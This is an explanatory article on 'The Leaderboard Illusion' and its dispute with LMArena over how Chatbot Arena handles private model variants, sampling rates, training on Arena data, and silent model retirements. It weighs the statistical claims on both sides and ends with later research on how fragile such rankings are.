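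It is still unclear where the safeguards fail. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry brief from the Frontier Model Forum on weapons and hacking risks, says the fault could lie in the model, in the separate filters that companies put around it, or in both. It recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, since more safety training for the model won't fix a filter that doesn't work in Swahili.

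## The Leaderboard Illusion and the dispute over Chatbot Arena

People who vote on Chatbot Arena ask anonymous models whatever they like, so the questions aren't limited to what the writers of a fixed exam such as MMLU thought to ask. The site opened in May 2023 and had collected more than 3 million votes by spring 2025. Its organisers, researchers at UC Berkeley, later renamed it LMArena, and it is now called Arena.

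LMArena, as the organisers then called themselves, disputed much of what Singh and colleagues wrote about the site in *The Leaderboard Illusion*.

### From votes to scores

Simply counting wins would be unfair to models that had faced strong opponents. Chatbot Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rate players from one-on-one contests. Each model has a rating R, its Arena score, and the chance that model A beats model B is

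P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two models with equal scores should each win half the time, and a model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time. The site's software finds the scores that make the actual votes most likely. It also gives each score an error margin because the number of votes is limited.

This method can compare two models that have never been paired in a battle, as long as they have had some of the same opponents. But it assumes that the votes are a fair sample of each model's performance, that the mix of questions stays much the same, and that a chain of battles connects every model to every other. Singh and colleagues argue that Chatbot Arena's practices undermined all three assumptions.

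### A complaint from a competitor

"The Leaderboard Illusion" grew out of a complaint about how Chatbot Arena treated one of Cohere's own models, Aya Expanse. After submitting it, the team noticed that users were seeing it much less often than proprietary models, which are available only through their owners' services. The team asked the organisers about this in November 2024 and learned that some companies were privately testing several versions of a model at once. The paper gives this account in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on a blog.

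The researchers also disclosed that their data included 43,729 battles that LMArena had shared with Cohere because they involved Cohere's models. They said that Cohere's own private tests in early 2025 were experiments for the paper, and that they hadn't told LMArena that two of the submissions were identical.

Cohere would benefit if Chatbot Arena limited private testing and showed open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, more often. This is a good reason to check the paper's interpretation carefully, but less of a reason to doubt its counts, which LMArena could compare with its own records. LMArena's point-by-point reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, doesn't dispute the number of private tests attributed to Meta.

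The study covers about two million battles, 243 models and 42 providers. The released data did not include private tests, so Singh and her coauthors also ran a script on the site from January to March 2025. They used it to collect 5,864 battles, about 150 a day, with prompts asking for each model's identity. The site discards votes when a response reveals which model wrote it, so the script should not have affected the scores.

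### Private testing

A private variant is an unreleased version of a model that appears on Chatbot Arena under a code name. Singh and colleagues found 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, as well as 10 from Google and seven from Amazon. Meta had another 16 on the image leaderboard, and no academic lab had any private variants.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" assigns each variant to a company based on its answers, such as "Llama, trained by Meta". This method is imperfect because a model can give the wrong name. Some of LMArena's own test systems gave their name as ChatGPT. About half of Meta's 27 variants identified themselves more than 20 times, but for seven the evidence is four answers or fewer. The total is therefore a little uncertain, though Meta would still be far ahead without those seven.

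A company could see every variant's score and publish only the best one. LMArena replied that any provider could test as many variants as the site could handle, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

So the practice wasn't secret, and Cohere could use it once it knew to ask. But in the same reply, LMArena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every provider may test multiple variants. The existing policy evidently hadn't made this clear, and a smaller lab could easily have missed the option.

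LMArena also defended the practice itself, saying in a statement quoted by The Decoder that if testing helps companies find the version that people prefer, "that's a positive thing". Llama 4 complicates this defence. LMArena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the version Meta had entered was customised to appeal to human voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena then added the publicly released version as a separate entry.

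### Luck and real improvement

Suppose a company tests ten equally good models, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. That is roughly the error after 1,200 votes per model, according to the formula in the paper's appendix. The highest-scoring model will, on average, score about 15 points too high. A 15-point lead implies a win rate of about 52% against any of the others, when the true rate is 50%. This overestimate shrinks as the model receives more votes. If the old votes still count, it halves, on average, after an equal number of new ones.

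If the variants really differ, the company will usually end up with a better model, and most of its advantage will remain however many people vote.

The paper's first simulation mixed these two effects and suggested that private testing could add 100 points or more. LMArena objected in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the simulation just drew scores from a bell curve, so the size of the gain depended on the width chosen for the curve. LMArena ran its own simulation with real Arena data and identical models, and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

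This objection was right, and the authors revised the paper on 12 May 2025. The new simulation generates battles and calculates scores from them with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, although a summary box in the same version still contains the old figure of about 100 points for ten.

The revised paper's appendix also estimates the effect of luck separately. It estimates the standard deviation of the error at about 347/√n for n votes, and multiplies this by √(2 ln N) for the best of N variants. With 3,000 votes and 50 identical variants, this gives 6.3 × 2.8, or 17.7 points. The formula slightly overestimates the effect. An exact calculation gives about 14 points, which is close to LMArena's 11, so the two sides roughly agree about luck.

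The remaining disagreement is about the rest of the gain. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the appendix gives a gain of about 56 points for the best of 50, and The Leaderboard Illusion describes all of it as bias. But with those numbers, about nine-tenths of the gain is real, in the sense that Arena's users do prefer the chosen model. Choosing a model this way is still unfair if only some companies know they can do it, and a model that pleases these users may not be better at anything else.

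The authors also privately tested models from the Aya Vision family on the live site. Two identical copies of the 8-billion-parameter model scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena pointed out that the first version of the paper had left out the error margins, which were about 20 points either way and overlapped. The revised version includes them. Two different versions of the 32-billion-parameter model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, though their margins still overlap slightly. The experiment included only one pair of each kind, which is enough to illustrate the problem but not to measure its size.

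But small errors matter on a crowded leaderboard. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, report that the top model won only 58% of the time against the model in 20th place. That win rate corresponds to a gap of about 56 points, or about three points per place, so gaining 15 points by luck could move a model up around five places. They also note that Arena doesn't allow ties in its rankings, so two models with overlapping margins of error still get different ranks.

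### Unequal sampling and data

The sampling rate is how often Chatbot Arena shows a given model to users. In the data scraped for "The Leaderboard Illusion", the highest rate on any one day was about 34% for models from Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI and 3.3% for Reka, a start-up. These peaks come from small samples. OpenAI's is from a day when GPT-4.5 appeared in 34 of the 100 battles collected.

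Over the whole life of the site, OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared an estimated 29.7%. The data is valuable because a company that runs its own model on the site sees the prompts users send to that model. Running more variants also brings in more prompts. Cohere's share rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it went from one variant to three.

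LMArena complained that "The Leaderboard Illusion" put open models at 8.8% when the correct figure was 40.9%. Most of the difference comes from definitions. The paper counts models with permissive licences as "open-source" and puts Llama and Gemma in a separate open-weight group. Slides that Singh and colleagues prepared for a conference give proprietary models 61.4% of the data and the two open groups together 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure but still leaves proprietary models with most of the data.

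LMArena said that it samples the best models more often, whoever makes them, because this gives users a better experience. That policy is reasonable for a website but harder to defend for a benchmark. The organisers had once proposed choosing the pairs of models whose votes would reduce uncertainty the most, but Singh and colleagues found no evidence that the site was doing this.

### Training on Arena data

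To measure how much this data could help, the authors trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model. Each had the same amount of instruction tuning, but Arena data made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the mixture. The models then answered 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena users. These prompts make up ArenaHard, the English original of m-ArenaHard. GPT-4o compared the models' answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

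| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the paper's "112%" gain. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has a fixed set of questions and uses a model as judge, so the result doesn't directly measure scores on the live site. This is correct, and the first abstracts were imprecise about it. The later conference version specifies that the gain was on ArenaHard. Still, "The Leaderboard Illusion" cites a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and Chatbot Arena rankings, so a large gain on ArenaHard would probably bring some gain on Chatbot Arena.

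Repeated questions would help too. About a fifth of 197,217 single-turn conversations that Cohere's models received from the site were duplicates or near-duplicates, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" interprets the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the models had learned to do well on one test rather than improved in general. The evidence for this is weaker, because practice with users' questions might well improve a model's conversation elsewhere without affecting its MMLU score. A set of open-ended prompts from another source would have been a better check. The experiment also doesn't show that any company trained on its Arena data in this way.

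### Models that disappeared

LMArena officially listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025, most of them without notice. The drop affected 80% of proprietary models and between 87% and 89% of open ones.

Retired models keep their old scores while the questions change. For example, Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that was good at Russian but was retired early would have missed the benefit. The Leaderboard Illusion describes a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, in which the mix of tasks shifted halfway through and one model was removed at that point. The final order of all four changed. A second simulation, in which some groups of models were rarely compared with each other, also produced wrong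 rankings.

Both simulations show what can go wrong under conditions the authors chose, but they don't measure how inaccurate the real leaderboard was. In its reply, LMArena didn't contest the count of 205 and promised to mark retired models clearly.

### The five recommendations and the policy now

The paper ends with five recommendations. Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, meet none of them in full.

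| Recommendation | Arena's current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested, with no withdrawals | Not adopted. Results for unreleased models go only to the company, which may withdraw a model. Tests of public models can't be stopped, and Arena publishes their scores. |
| Set a public limit on private variants, the same for every provider | Not adopted. Providers may test multiple variants, subject to the system's constraints. |
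| Retire models by clear rules, in equal proportion from proprietary, open-weight and open-source groups | Partly adopted. There is a public list of retired models, but the policy gives only examples of reasons and has no proportions. |
| Choose battles to reduce uncertainty in the scores | Not adopted. Sampling of public models is "typically uniform", with adjustments. |
| Disclose all tested models, retirements and sampling rates | Partly adopted. Arena lists retired models and logs changes of method, but doesn't promise to disclose private variants or sampling rates. |

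Arena also now labels a model's score "preliminary" if the company tested the model anonymously before releasing it. The label stays until enough new votes arrive, which remove most of the effect of luck on the score. LMArena had originally promised this only for companies that tested more than ten models in parallel. The current rule is broader, but Arena no longer specifies how many votes are enough. A company that wants a score before its model's general release must also confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, which should prevent another case like Llama 4.

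Arena says that it reweights votes so that showing some models more often doesn't bias the scores. That would address the statistical concern but not the concern about who receives the data. Arena's wording on sampling has also become vaguer since the April version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), which gave extra sampling for new and leading models as an example of an adjustment. The current version gives no example.

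### Reception and later research

NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2025. Meta's name no longer appears in the conference abstract, which refers instead to "one provider" that tested 27 variants before releasing a model that took second place.

In a blog post, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter (2025) calls the paper "fascinating" and treats Chatbot Arena as one of several good leaderboards that companies have gamed.

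Later studies have mostly tested how fragile such rankings are rather than recounting the private variants. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues report that removing two of 57,477 votes was enough to replace one version of GPT-4 with another at the top of Chatbot Arena. This shows that first place can mean little. It is a worst case, though, because they searched for the votes whose removal would most easily change the leader, and the two models were nearly tied.

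Chance also raises the top scores on leaderboards other than Chatbot Arena. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated that chance added between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points to the highest score on each of 14 benchmark leaderboards. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, was 0.9 points. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points.

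Other research examines whether companies can gain by openly entering copies of a model. Hays and colleagues proved that a company can improve its chance of first place by submitting copies of its own model, even if voters behave exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, because each copy has another chance of scoring high by luck. In simulations with Arena data, they found that some models could climb substantially with one or a few copies. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) studies an indirect version, in which someone adds up to ten copies of a third model, chosen because its pattern of wins and losses raises the ranking of the model they want to promote.

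This supports the statistical argument in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, although Hays and colleagues assume that every model a company submits becomes public. They propose that companies rank their own models in advance. When the votes contradict a company's ranking, all the models involved get the lowest of their scores, so a copy that scores well by luck brings almost no benefit. The method wouldn't stop selective publication by itself, because a company could test models in private and submit only the one that scores best.
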